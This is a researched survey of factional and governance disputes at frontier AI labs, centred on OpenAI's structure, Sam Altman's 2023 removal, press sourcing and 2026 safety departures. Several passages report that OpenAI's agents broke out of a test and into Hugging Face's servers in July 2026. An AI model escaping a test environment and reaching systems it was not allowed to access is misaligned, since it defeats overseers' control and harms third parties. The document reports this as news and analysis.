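# Internal factions and governance disputes at frontier AI labs: what the accounts say and how reliable they are

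## The companies, their governance and the groups in dispute

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Journalists, authors and courts have described disputes at five of them: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Founders, directors and employees have fallen out over how dangerous the technology is, how fast to sell it, whether their leaders tell the truth, and who has final authority. Several of these disputes ended in resignations or dismissals, and one went before a jury.

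A faction is a group inside a company that shares a view of the company's direction and acts together on it. Two people who resign over the same decision are not necessarily a faction, because they may not have planned it together. A governance dispute is a conflict over who may decide, who must be told, and who can remove whom. OpenAI has had the most public one, which is hard to understand without knowing the company's unusual legal structure.

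### Who can dismiss the chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit cannot sell shares, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary to raise money. OpenAI explained at the time that each investor's return was capped and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

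OpenAI's nonprofit wholly owned a small managing company that controlled the business, while a separate holding company pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, employees and investors, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Investors could therefore put in billions without getting a vote on who ran the company. The nonprofit's board held that power. OpenAI (2023) described the board as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" in the notice announcing Sam Altman's departure as chief executive.

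He was back within days. A *Harvard Law Review* survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, attributes his return to Microsoft, the main investor, and to a workforce that the company could not replace. How much each mattered is debatable, but the board had the legal power to dismiss him and could not prevent his return.

Sam Altman's removal and return set off the effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI's first proposal, in December 2024, would have left the nonprofit as a separate charity with no control over the business. The company dropped that part and announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge (OpenAI, 2025). The recapitalisation, which exchanged the old capped stakes for ordinary shares, took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business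 became OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. At closing, the Foundation held 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

The Foundation can now dismiss the chief executive only through the Group's board, which hires and fires him, as at an ordinary Delaware corporation. The Foundation decides who sits on that board through a special class of shares, Class N. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) agreed with OpenAI, the holder of those shares has the sole right to appoint the Group's directors and can also remove them. Delaware News (2025) reported that Delaware's Attorney General made the same powers a condition of her consent.

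Under the California memorandum, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot serve as a director of the Group.

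How much this matters in practice is disputed. Shareholders can also remove Group directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a critique by a coalition that had opposed the original plan. If every share carries one vote and holdings are as they were at closing, the other shareholders would need about nine-tenths of their combined shares to remove a director without the Foundation's votes, and could not do it without Microsoft's. Later share sales may have changed these figures.

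The overlap between the two boards seems to be the bigger weakness. At the recapitalisation, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the Group's board, including Altman, so almost everyone with the power to replace the company's directors was one of them. In a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit board's firing of Altman in November 2023 is a large exception, although the directors lost that dispute.

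Some later evidence also counts against him. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports Kolter's 2026 testimony that his committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had met no pushback. The coalition does not know when or why the committee made these requests. So the committee does use its power, but it's unclear whether it has ever stopped the company from doing something the company badly wanted to do.

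The same update criticized OpenAI for not yet naming a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which the California memorandum requires it to do within a year. OpenAI had instead added the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, according to the Foundation's announcement. The Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021. He joins the safety committee and has no vote on the Group's board.

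According to NDTV Profit's reading of Anthropic's October 2026 stock-market filing (*Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the company's directors but cannot itself dismiss the chief executive. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters.

Google DeepMind is part of Google. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to Google's management, which answers to the board of Alphabet, the parent company. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and controlling shareholder, so he could replace a board that dismissed him. Musk runs and controls xAI.

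A dispute between staff and the chief executive turned into a fight over his job at OpenAI, but this is unlikely to happen at Meta or xAI. That difference may partly explain why the record on OpenAI is so much fuller, so the number of stories about OpenAI is weak evidence that the other companies are calmer.

### Chronology

- 2015: Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit.
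- 2018: Musk leaves OpenAI's board.
- 2019: OpenAI creates the capped-profit company, and Microsoft invests.
- 2020–21: Dario Amodei and several colleagues leave OpenAI and found Anthropic.
- 17–21 November 2023: OpenAI's board removes Altman, appoints two interim chief executives in turn, and takes him back.
- 2024: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the leaders of OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, resign in May, and other safety staff leave during the year.
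- 28 October 2025: OpenAI completes its recapitalisation.
- April–May 2026: Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI goes to trial and fails.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, break out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- About 1 October 2026: OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers.

Musk had accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a charity. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The judge adopted that finding and dismissed the claims. The three weeks of trial testimony are more useful to a historian than the outcome.

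### Safety staff and effective altruists

Safety-focused staff are employees whose job or stated priority is preventing serious harm from AI systems. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that seeks to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Many of its members care chiefly about global poverty or animal welfare, but part of the movement treats preventing AI catastrophe as a top priority. The two groups overlap because people from that part of the movement have taken safety jobs at the labs. Donors from the same part have also funded safety research outside the labs.

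The overlap between safety-focused staff and effective altruism (EA) is also partial. A security engineer who works to keep a model out of criminals' hands is safety-focused staff whether or not she has any interest in the movement. Conversely, Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to EA, but was never an OpenAI employee. The Associated Press report on the latest dismissals, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), identified the three by their work and did not mention EA. Calling such people "the EAs" is a claim about their beliefs, and it needs evidence beyond a job title.

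Neither group is necessarily a faction. The three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, worked on safety and alignment, and two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). They published a joint letter after losing their jobs, which is weak evidence that they had acted together before.

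The people involved in the November 2023 dispute are even harder to sort into camps. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had complained to the board about Altman's management, and Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, told Altman he was fired. Both then signed the staff letter demanding his return, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article about Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志.

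### Risk, pace and trust

The opinions attributed to "the safety side" cover at least three separate disagreements, and a person's position on one doesn't determine their position on the others. People who write about that side tend to treat these opinions as a single set.

Disagreement about risk concerns how likely these systems are to cause serious harm and what would be enough to prevent it. One example comes from the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. According to the coalition Not For Private Gain, on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by agents to a test in progress and advised that stopping it "was not required". Citing details OpenAI released, the coalition argues that the break-in was foreseeable and avoidable. It may be right, but the advice alone doesn't show that anyone lied or was chasing revenue, because the responders could have simply misjudged the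 danger.

Commercial pace means how quickly to release products and how much investors' money to take. Someone who thinks the danger is grave may still want to move fast because they believe a careful company should arrive before a careless one, while someone who thinks talk of catastrophe is overblown may want slower releases because the products aren't ready. Financial incentives can also create pressure for speed. The Foundation holds a warrant, a right to extra shares, that pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Not For Private Gain objected that this gives even the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed where caution might serve the public better.

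Distrust of a leader is another source of dispute, distinct from disagreement about AI. OpenAI's board said it removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, as O'Brien (2023) reported the next day. The board did not cite a dangerous model or a rushed product, and a director could believe its charge while sharing all of Altman's views about AI. A law firm that examined the affair for OpenAI later concluded that his conduct did not mandate removal.

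The three are hard to separate because one event can involve all of them. According to 中国企业家杂志's summary of Hao's book, after OpenAI closed its 2019 deal with Microsoft, some members of Amodei's team came to think that Microsoft had obtained wider access to the technology than Altman had described to them. That complaint could be about who should hold a powerful model, what OpenAI gave Microsoft in return for its money, or whether Altman had been honest with them. It was probably some of each, but a magazine's summary of a book is too indirect a source to establish how much each mattered.

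The two sides in the October 2026 dismissals disagree about what kind of dispute they are having. Balesni wrote that he believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI replied that they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and denied that the decision had anything to do with raising concerns. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continued work with outside safety researchers. If it does, the open disagreement is mostly about trust rather than policy, and this time the company is the side that lacks trust.

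### What the attribution terms mean

Much of what outsiders know about these companies comes from unnamed sources, so the conventions for attribution matter. Reporters may quote a source who speaks on the record by name. If the source speaks on background, reporters may use the information but must replace the name with an agreed description, such as "a former employee". Newsrooms differ on the details, including whether reporters may quote a background source directly.

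"People familiar with the matter" is a stock phrase for anonymous sources. A reader can infer that the reporter thought these people knew something, but cannot tell whether they witnessed the events or heard about them from someone else, what they stood to gain, or whether two of them got the story from the same colleague.

Independent corroboration, meaning support from a source that does not draw on the same person or document, is much stronger evidence than repetition. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) shares most of its wording with the Associated Press report on the dismissals. The two amount to one report, plus the text of OpenAI's statement, which ETV Bharat printed at length. Goldman's account of the Musk verdict likewise credits CNBC, Reuters and a Wired reporter for much of its courtroom detail.

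Named sources can be held accountable for what they say, but they can still be wrong. In its statement on the dismissals, OpenAI referred to a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers' letter described, but did not specify the breach. Balesni, also on the record, wrote that he had never shared the company's intellectual property. Both parties have a good deal at stake, and an outsider can't tell from the statements alone which is accurate.

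### Competing readings of the conflict

Four explanations recur, and most writers combine at least two of them.

- The conflict is a clash of beliefs about risk, in which people who take catastrophe seriously keep colliding with colleagues who think the danger smaller or the existing precautions sufficient.
- It is a failure of candour towards a board, as OpenAI's directors alleged in 2023 and as Musk argued again in 2026, when he said they had picked up on the same deceptive conduct that led him to stop funding the company.
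- It is a contest for money and control, which is how each side described the other at the trial that the Associated Press covered in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026): Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of stealing a charity, and they answered that he had sued because he could not have the company to himself.
- It is a donor network's bid for influence, in the view of critics who think effective altruists used grants, board seats and hiring to steer the labs, where the movement's defenders see donors paying for safety research that few others would fund.

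## News reports written while the events were unfolding

When OpenAI's directors removed Altman in November 2023, reporters had to write their first stories before almost anyone outside the board knew why. The idea that the directors acted over safety and the rival idea that they could not trust what Altman told them both date from those first hours. Some of what people still believe about that week comes from those early stories.

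### The removal, day by day

The board announced Altman's departure on Friday, 17 November, in a notice on OpenAI's website. The directors wrote that after a "deliberative review process" they had found him "not consistently candid" with them, and that this had hindered their work. They gave no example. The Associated Press (2023) asked a company spokesperson what the alleged lack of candour was about and got no immediate reply.

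The remaining directors were Sutskever, Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. They made Murati interim chief executive, said they had "utmost confidence" in her, and announced that Brockman would step down as board chairman but remain OpenAI's president. He quit the same afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*, so part of the only official account was out of date within hours.

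Brockman then gave the most detailed account of the day in a post on X. He wrote that Sutskever had told Altman the news on a video call around noon, and minutes later had told Brockman that he had been removed from the board. As far as Brockman knew, Murati had found out the night before and the other managers only afterwards. He knew first-hand about his own call but not Altman's, and he could describe how the directors had acted but couldn't explain why.

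More resignations followed that night. *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens* named Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team that evaluated risks from AI; and Szymon Sidor. Victor and Efrati wrote it for The Information, a subscription news site that covers technology companies. They cited "several people with knowledge of the situation", who said the three had told associates they were leaving. This is second-hand at best, but a resignation is easy to check, and a false rumour of one is hard to sustain.

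On Saturday morning Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the decision had nothing to do with "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". He attributed it to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. By then investors were trying to get Altman back, and one of them, Vinod Khosla, did so openly on X. The Verge reported that evening that the directors were discussing Altman's return. A source close to Altman told its reporters that the board had agreed in principle to resign and had then let a deadline pass. That source was on Altman's side of the negotiation and so had an obvious reason to describe the board as wavering.

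Murati used her two days in charge to push for the return of Altman and Brockman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an overview of the week from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

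By Monday morning, several hundred employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. By the end of the day, more than 700 of about 770 had signed. Sutskever signed too, and posted on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Infobae, the Argentine news site, mentions his regret in its 2026 survey of OpenAI's departures. The Information reported on Monday morning that investors hoped Altman would return if the board resigned, so his move to Microsoft was less settled than Nadella's announcement had suggested.

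Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board. Its members would be Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; the economist Lawrence Summers; and D'Angelo, the only director who stayed from the previous board. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back. Unnamed sources told reporters that Altman had also accepted an investigation into what had happened.

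### Why the safety explanation spread faster

By Friday night, journalists were reporting a second explanation alongside the board's. The technology journalist Kara Swisher posted that, according to her sources, Altman's push for profit and speed had put him at odds with a nonprofit side that wanted more caution. Bloomberg, citing an unnamed person, reported that he had clashed with directors, especially Sutskever, over how fast to develop and sell the technology and how to limit its harms. *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI 'Safety'*, in The Information, drew on a transcript of an emergency staff meeting at which employees asked Sutskever whether Altman's removal was a coup. He rejected the word and replied that the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission.

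SiliconANGLE updated *AI coup* (2023), its story about the board's announcement, that same evening to add the resignations that The Information had reported and possible reasons for the announcement.

The directors' silence was a large part of why the safety explanation spread. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) pointed out on Saturday that the board had said nothing since its announcement, which left room for speculation. Only a handful of people had the particulars that a charge of dishonesty needs, such as what Altman said, to whom, and what was true. The safety explanation was a reasonable guess and a better story, and anyone could put it together from public facts about the nonprofit's mission, the speed of the business and Sutskever's research. The board's own announcement had also emphasized the mission.

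Lightcap's memo was evidence against malfeasance, and several newsrooms had it by Saturday. Axios and the Financial Times had seen it, and The Star's *OpenAI CEO's ouster was over "breakdown of communications," not "malfeasance"* (2023) carried a Reuters report based on a copy Reuters had viewed. These reports establish that the memo was real, but not that Lightcap was right. He was not a director, and he wrote in the same memo that the announcement "took us all by surprise". He was passing on what he had been able to learn from the board in less than a day.

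Shear, too, was repeating what the directors had just told him when he wrote on X, as he took the job, that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. He had less reason than Lightcap to protect the company's past conduct. Madry's resignation also suggests that the dispute was not between people who wanted to move cautiously and people who wanted to move fast. He led a team that evaluated AI risks, so in such a dispute he would be expected to side with the board, but he was among the first people to quit after Altman's dismissal. One person's choice is weak evidence about a whole company, though, and he may have been objecting to how the board had acted.

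Reporters kept repeating the safety explanation after the denials arrived. A Financial Times story reposted by Today in the Markets quotes Lightcap's denial and, a few lines later, says that tensions had been "brewing within the company". Both statements may well be true. People at OpenAI did disagree about safety, but a reader who sees the two statements together will naturally conclude that the disagreement caused the dismissal, and neither statement gives a reason to think so.

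On Tuesday The New York Times reported a quarrel that fits both explanations. Altman had complained to Toner about a research paper she had co-written, because he thought it criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. The paper was about safety, but they were arguing about how a director may speak about the company in public, and such an argument could easily damage trust on both sides.

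The candour explanation was the better supported one, given what outsiders knew by the end of that week. The directors who had made the decision gave it themselves, and two executives who had talked to them repeated something close to it. But the directors would not give a single example. Former directors gave examples only later, some of them under oath.

### What the staff letter can and cannot show

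More than nine in ten employees signed the letter threatening to leave, and Altman's supporters have treated this as an endorsement of him. It certainly showed the employees' power over the board, since the directors had no way to counter the threat.

The employees' letter is weak evidence of what its signatories believed. The board had not told them what Altman was supposed to have done, so they could not have been judging the charge. Many were judging the process, which had been abrupt and badly explained. An employee could think the directors had bungled the removal without having a view on Altman's honesty.

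They also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. For many staff this was the first chance to turn paper wealth into cash, and reporters wrote at the time that the turmoil had put the sale in doubt. A signature therefore doesn't show whether an employee admired Altman or cared only about the sale.

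An open letter also puts pressure on people to sign, because colleagues can see who has signed and, once most of a team has, not signing can look like dissent. The following month, Business Insider reported, citing unnamed employees, that some had felt pressure to sign and that few had really wanted to work for Microsoft. These sources are a little more believable because they spoke after Altman had won, when admitting to doubts was, if anything, riskier than before. But their accounts don't show how many others felt the same.

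Threatening to leave also carried little risk for the signatories, who wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. The threat worked, so they never had to act on it, and nobody knows how many would have left.

The letter is evidence against the picture of two organised camps. If a large safety faction had backed the board, a sizeable group should have refused to sign. Fewer than 70 people did not sign, and some of them may have been on holiday or asleep. Either the faction was tiny, or its members put keeping the company together (or their shares) ahead of the dispute. In the second case, they were barely a faction, because they didn't act together when it mattered most.

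### The Q* report

Reuters published the most dramatic version of the safety explanation the day after the settlement. In *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster, sources say*, Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023) reported that several researchers had written to the directors before the removal, warning that a discovery could threaten humanity. The story linked the letter to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). One source said the new model could solve some mathematical problems at the level of schoolchildren. Language models at the time were unreliable at problems with a single right answer, so some researchers took the result as a sign that a more general ability to reason would follow.

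The reporters disclosed that they relied on two people familiar with the matter, had not seen the letter, and could not verify what the model could do. The people who wrote the letter did not respond to them. Their sources described the letter as one item on a longer list of the board's grievances, but other outlets mostly left this out when they repeated the story.

A person familiar with the matter immediately disputed the Reuters report, telling The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. That source was also anonymous, so both accounts relied on unnamed people. Accounts of a message that Murati had sent to staff also conflicted. One of Reuters' sources said that she had acknowledged both the project and the letter in it, while OpenAI's spokesperson said that she had only warned employees about forthcoming media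 stories, without commenting on their accuracy.

The project was real. When The Verge asked Altman about the story a week later, he called it an "unfortunate leak", which suggests it was not invented. Reuters reported in 2024 that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry, and it seems to have contributed to o1, the company's first reasoning model, released that September. But this only shows that the sources knew something about OpenAI's research. They could still be wrong about the board, because an engineer may know a great deal about a model and have heard only gossip about the directors. Nobody has published the letter, and the claim that it influenced the directors still rests on the original sources.

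### The New York Times on Murati

*Key OpenAI Executive Played a Pivotal Role in Sam Altman's Ouster* (Isaac, Mickle and Metz, 2024), published in the New York Times in March 2024, shifted attention from the technology to the managers. It reported that Murati had written Altman a private memo questioning how he ran the company and had then taken her concerns to the board. According to unnamed sources, this helped the directors reach their decision. The story also reported that Sutskever had taken similar complaints to the board.

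Murati's lawyer said claims that she had approached the board to get Altman fired or had supported its decision were "flat wrong." Murati wrote to staff that she had never gone to the directors with feedback about Altman, but that individual directors had come to her and she had given them feedback he had already heard. Sutskever's lawyer denied that his client had approached the board, and Sutskever later answered questions about Altman's removal under oath.

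Murati's denial is narrower than it sounds, because she agreed that she had criticisms of Altman and that directors heard them from her. She disputed who had started the conversation and what she had wanted from it. The Times' sources could have been honestly mistaken on both points, since a director who had already begun asking questions might well remember her answers as criticisms she had volunteered. Her lawyer suggested instead that former directors were trying to shift the blame to her. If some of them were among the sources, they had a reason to make the decision look less like their own idea, but the Times called its sources "people," so a reader can't tell whether they were.

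Regardless of who made the first move, in both versions the directors collected complaints about Altman's management in the weeks before they acted, and neither version describes them as worried about a dangerous model.

### Brockman, cybersecurity and a predicted showdown

By late 2026, Brockman had become the central figure in this kind of reporting. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* opens with a phone call in August in which he told Denise Dresser, who had been chief revenue officer for eight months, that her time at OpenAI was coming to an end. The opening presents the call as fact and does not say who described it to the reporters. The information must have come from Brockman or Dresser, directly or through others.

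Dresser's departure is a matter of record. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) had reported it in August, along with the choice of Dali Rajic, president of the cybersecurity company Wiz, as her replacement. Brockman thanked her in a blog post and presented the change as a new phase for the business, but did not write that he had pushed her out. One of Axios' unnamed sources called that summer's departures a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leaders. This fits The Information's version, but the source plainly sided with the people doing the clearing.

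The move towards cybersecurity is well supported by on-the-record statements. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Brockman would announce wider access to the company's tools for critical infrastructure and public bodies at a summit for roughly 300 security leaders (*OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement*, 2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Says Hugging Face Incident Was A Window* reported that he had already told CNBC OpenAI was moving "urgently" on cybersecurity. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* quoted his admission on his blog that the Hugging Face break-in showed the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models.

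No other outlet seems to have reported the showdown independently, though there was certainly friction over safety at OpenAI in 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left in July as the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president. Axios also listed the departures of Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, Joshua Achiam, formerly head of mission alignment, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. It cited a Wired report of a messy reorganisation of the alignment teams. The three dismissals came in October. None of this shows that Brockman's cybersecurity plans were the cause, and according to Infobae's survey, people left for many reasons, including health, closed projects and new companies.

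Brockman's own statements don't sound as if he is preparing for a conflict. He said in a Bloomberg podcast that OpenAI had slowed several training runs after the break-in and put its processes through a "very painful" readjustment, according to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026). He added that he stays out of decisions on which research gets computing power as far as he can. If so, he has less direct control over the safety teams' resources than his growing role would suggest. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he and Altman both firmly oppose any gradual handover of control to AI. An executive with a stock-market listing ahead of him would say such things whether or not he meant them, so they are poor evidence of harmony. They do show that a conflict, if one is coming, won't be over whether the danger exists.

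"Cybersecurity" here could also mean either selling tools that find flaws in customers' software or protecting OpenAI's own systems from thieves and from its own agents. Safety staff might resent the first as a distraction but welcome the second as part of their job. Readers can't tell from the headline which is meant, and those who read nothing else will probably imagine a repeat of the 2023 story with Brockman in Altman's place.

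An open dispute over outside safety inspectors did break out in November 2026. Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". OpenAI then signed up four organisations as "embedded assessors", and several researchers objected that the terms fell well short of the promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. This dispute is far easier to assess than the predicted showdown because the critics gave their names and one of the assessors, Apollo Research, published its terms.

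*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, explains that under those terms Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule guards against gossip, but employees with a complaint that OpenAI won't confirm will still have a reason to call a journalist.

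### Warnings about security

NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* relied on five people familiar with the matter, who said that staff had complained to OpenAI's leaders and board about weak security since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. They said that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects, and that some employees thought management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI's spokesperson did not answer that charge directly, but said that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme working.

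This report is better supported than most of those from November 2023. Its five sources may still have heard the same story from one another, but the reporters had other material as well. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, had written on X under his own name that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The Justice Department had charged an OpenAI engineer in October with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven, and secret recording by an insider is a different problem from loose access to code, but the charge makes the general worry about security harder to dismiss.

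One detail can be compared with a statement on the record. A single unnamed source said that a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security work in August. Brockman has said publicly, according to Business Today, that the company paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint". The first figure counts engineers and the second counts projects, and Brockman did not confirm that anyone had ignored warnings for years. Still, the source evidently knew what was going on inside the company that summer.

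## Books on OpenAI and the split that created Anthropic

During the week of Altman's removal, the directors would not give reporters any examples of the dishonesty they alleged. Several examples appeared eighteen months later in two books published on the same day in May 2025. Karen Hao, who has reported on AI since 2018, wrote *Empire of AI*, and Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal wrote *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman.

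One of Hao's examples involves the Deployment Safety Board, an internal panel that had to approve OpenAI's releases. She writes that in 2022 Altman spent a day with the directors and praised the panel's safeguards for GPT-4. Afterwards an employee mentioned to one of the independent directors that Microsoft had already released GPT-4 to some users in India without the panel's approval, which Altman had not brought up. This makes the choice between "safety" and "candour" that dominated the early coverage look somewhat false, because a director could lose trust in Altman over what he left out about a safety procedure. The example doesn't prove, however, that he knew about the breach and hid it.

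Hagey's main contribution is her account of who started Altman's removal. According to Shakeel Hashim's *Book Review* in Transformer, which covers both books, she reports that Murati and Sutskever set it in motion, rather than the independent directors. In her account, Murati complained at length about Altman's management, while Sutskever thought him dishonest and was terrified that Altman would find out they were talking to the board. This contradicts lawyers for Murati and Sutskever, who denied in 2024 that their clients had approached the board. Hashim thought that Hao corroborated nearly everything in Hagey's book, though the two authors probably interviewed many of the same people.

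The books differ more over what the conflict was about. The clearest example is the departure of Dario Amodei and his colleagues in 2020, for which several parties have given explanations that are not entirely consistent.

### Who talked to the authors

OpenAI refused to cooperate with Hao on the book, so she had to rely on people who would talk without its approval. The company had earlier let her into its offices for a profile that MIT Technology Review published in 2020, and Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* describes her as one of the few journalists who have seen the company from inside. The Nation (2025) notes that she had little direct access but drew on company memos and Slack messages.

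Hao still had many sources. Justin Hendrix, who interviewed her for Tech Policy Press, put the total at 300 interviews with around 260 people. About 90 were current or former OpenAI executives and employees, and about 40 came from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Roughly half worked at none of these companies, including content moderators in Kenya and people in Chile who opposed a data centre. The people in this half matter a great deal to Hao's argument but can't tell her anything about OpenAI's factions.

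Hagey conducted more than 250 interviews, according to the publisher's description of *The Optimist* on the Linden Tree Books site. She talked to Altman's family, friends, teachers, mentors, co-founders, colleagues and investors, and spent hours with Altman. Her figure counts interviews and Hao's 260 counts people, so the two aren't directly comparable. The mix of sources suits a biography, because people such as schoolteachers can help explain Altman's character, though they can't explain what happened at a board meeting in 2023.

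In her author's note, Hao says she reconstructed dialogue from people's memories or from notes made at the time, and used recordings or transcripts where the endnotes mention them. She and her fact-checkers asked people to repeat remembered quotations over several months to see whether they stayed the same. She also required at least two people, or documents, to support each scene. That is a demanding standard for a book of this kind, but a consistent memory can still be wrong, and two people on the same side of a quarrel may remember it in the same way.

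A scene from the second day of the November 2023 crisis illustrates the rule. Hao writes that the directors confronted Altman in a mediated discussion about his claim to Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. She quotes him as replying, "Well, I thought you could have said that. I don't know," and describes him as caught red-handed. Few people were in the discussion and Altman did not cooperate with the book, so the quote probably comes from someone on the directors' side. It may be accurate, but "caught red-handed" is a judgement, and someone who sympathised with Altman might have seen a tired man trying to remember a conversation.

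Shortly before Hao's book was published, Altman publicly recommended two competing books, posting that they were the only forthcoming ones in which OpenAI had taken part. One was Hagey's book about him, and the other was a book about the company by Ashlee Vance, Musk's biographer. Altman added that Vance was the only author OpenAI had let into meetings. Hao discussed the post, and OpenAI's silence towards her, with Big Think. Vance was still working on his book when the other two appeared. His access will raise the opposite problem from Hao's lack of it, because OpenAI could choose which meetings he saw.

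Hagey's access did not make her book flattering. W. W. Norton's page for *The Optimist* quotes Tim Wu in The New York Times, who called the book critical and mentioned Altman's cooperation in the same sentence. Publishers pick the kindest reviews, but one that calls the book critical of its subject isn't an obvious choice for promoting a tribute. Hashim has a narrower complaint, that Hagey sometimes lets Altman have the last word too easily, especially on the non-disparagement agreements that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. On that subject, he finds Hao more willing to say that Altman lied.

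Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, covered the field most broadly but wrote the least about these disputes. His *Genius Makers* (2021) tells the story of the researchers who made neural networks work and the companies, chiefly Google and Facebook, that competed to hire them. It draws on interviews with more than 400 people over eight years. The book came out two months before Anthropic announced itself, so it can't explain the split. It is useful here because it describes some of the people involved before they fell out, and was written when nobody had a reason to rewrite the past. Hao told Hendrix in *The Saga at OpenAI* (2023) that the book was her source for the detail that Sutskever, as a student, did handstand push-ups when a research idea excited him.

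### One book about power and one about a person

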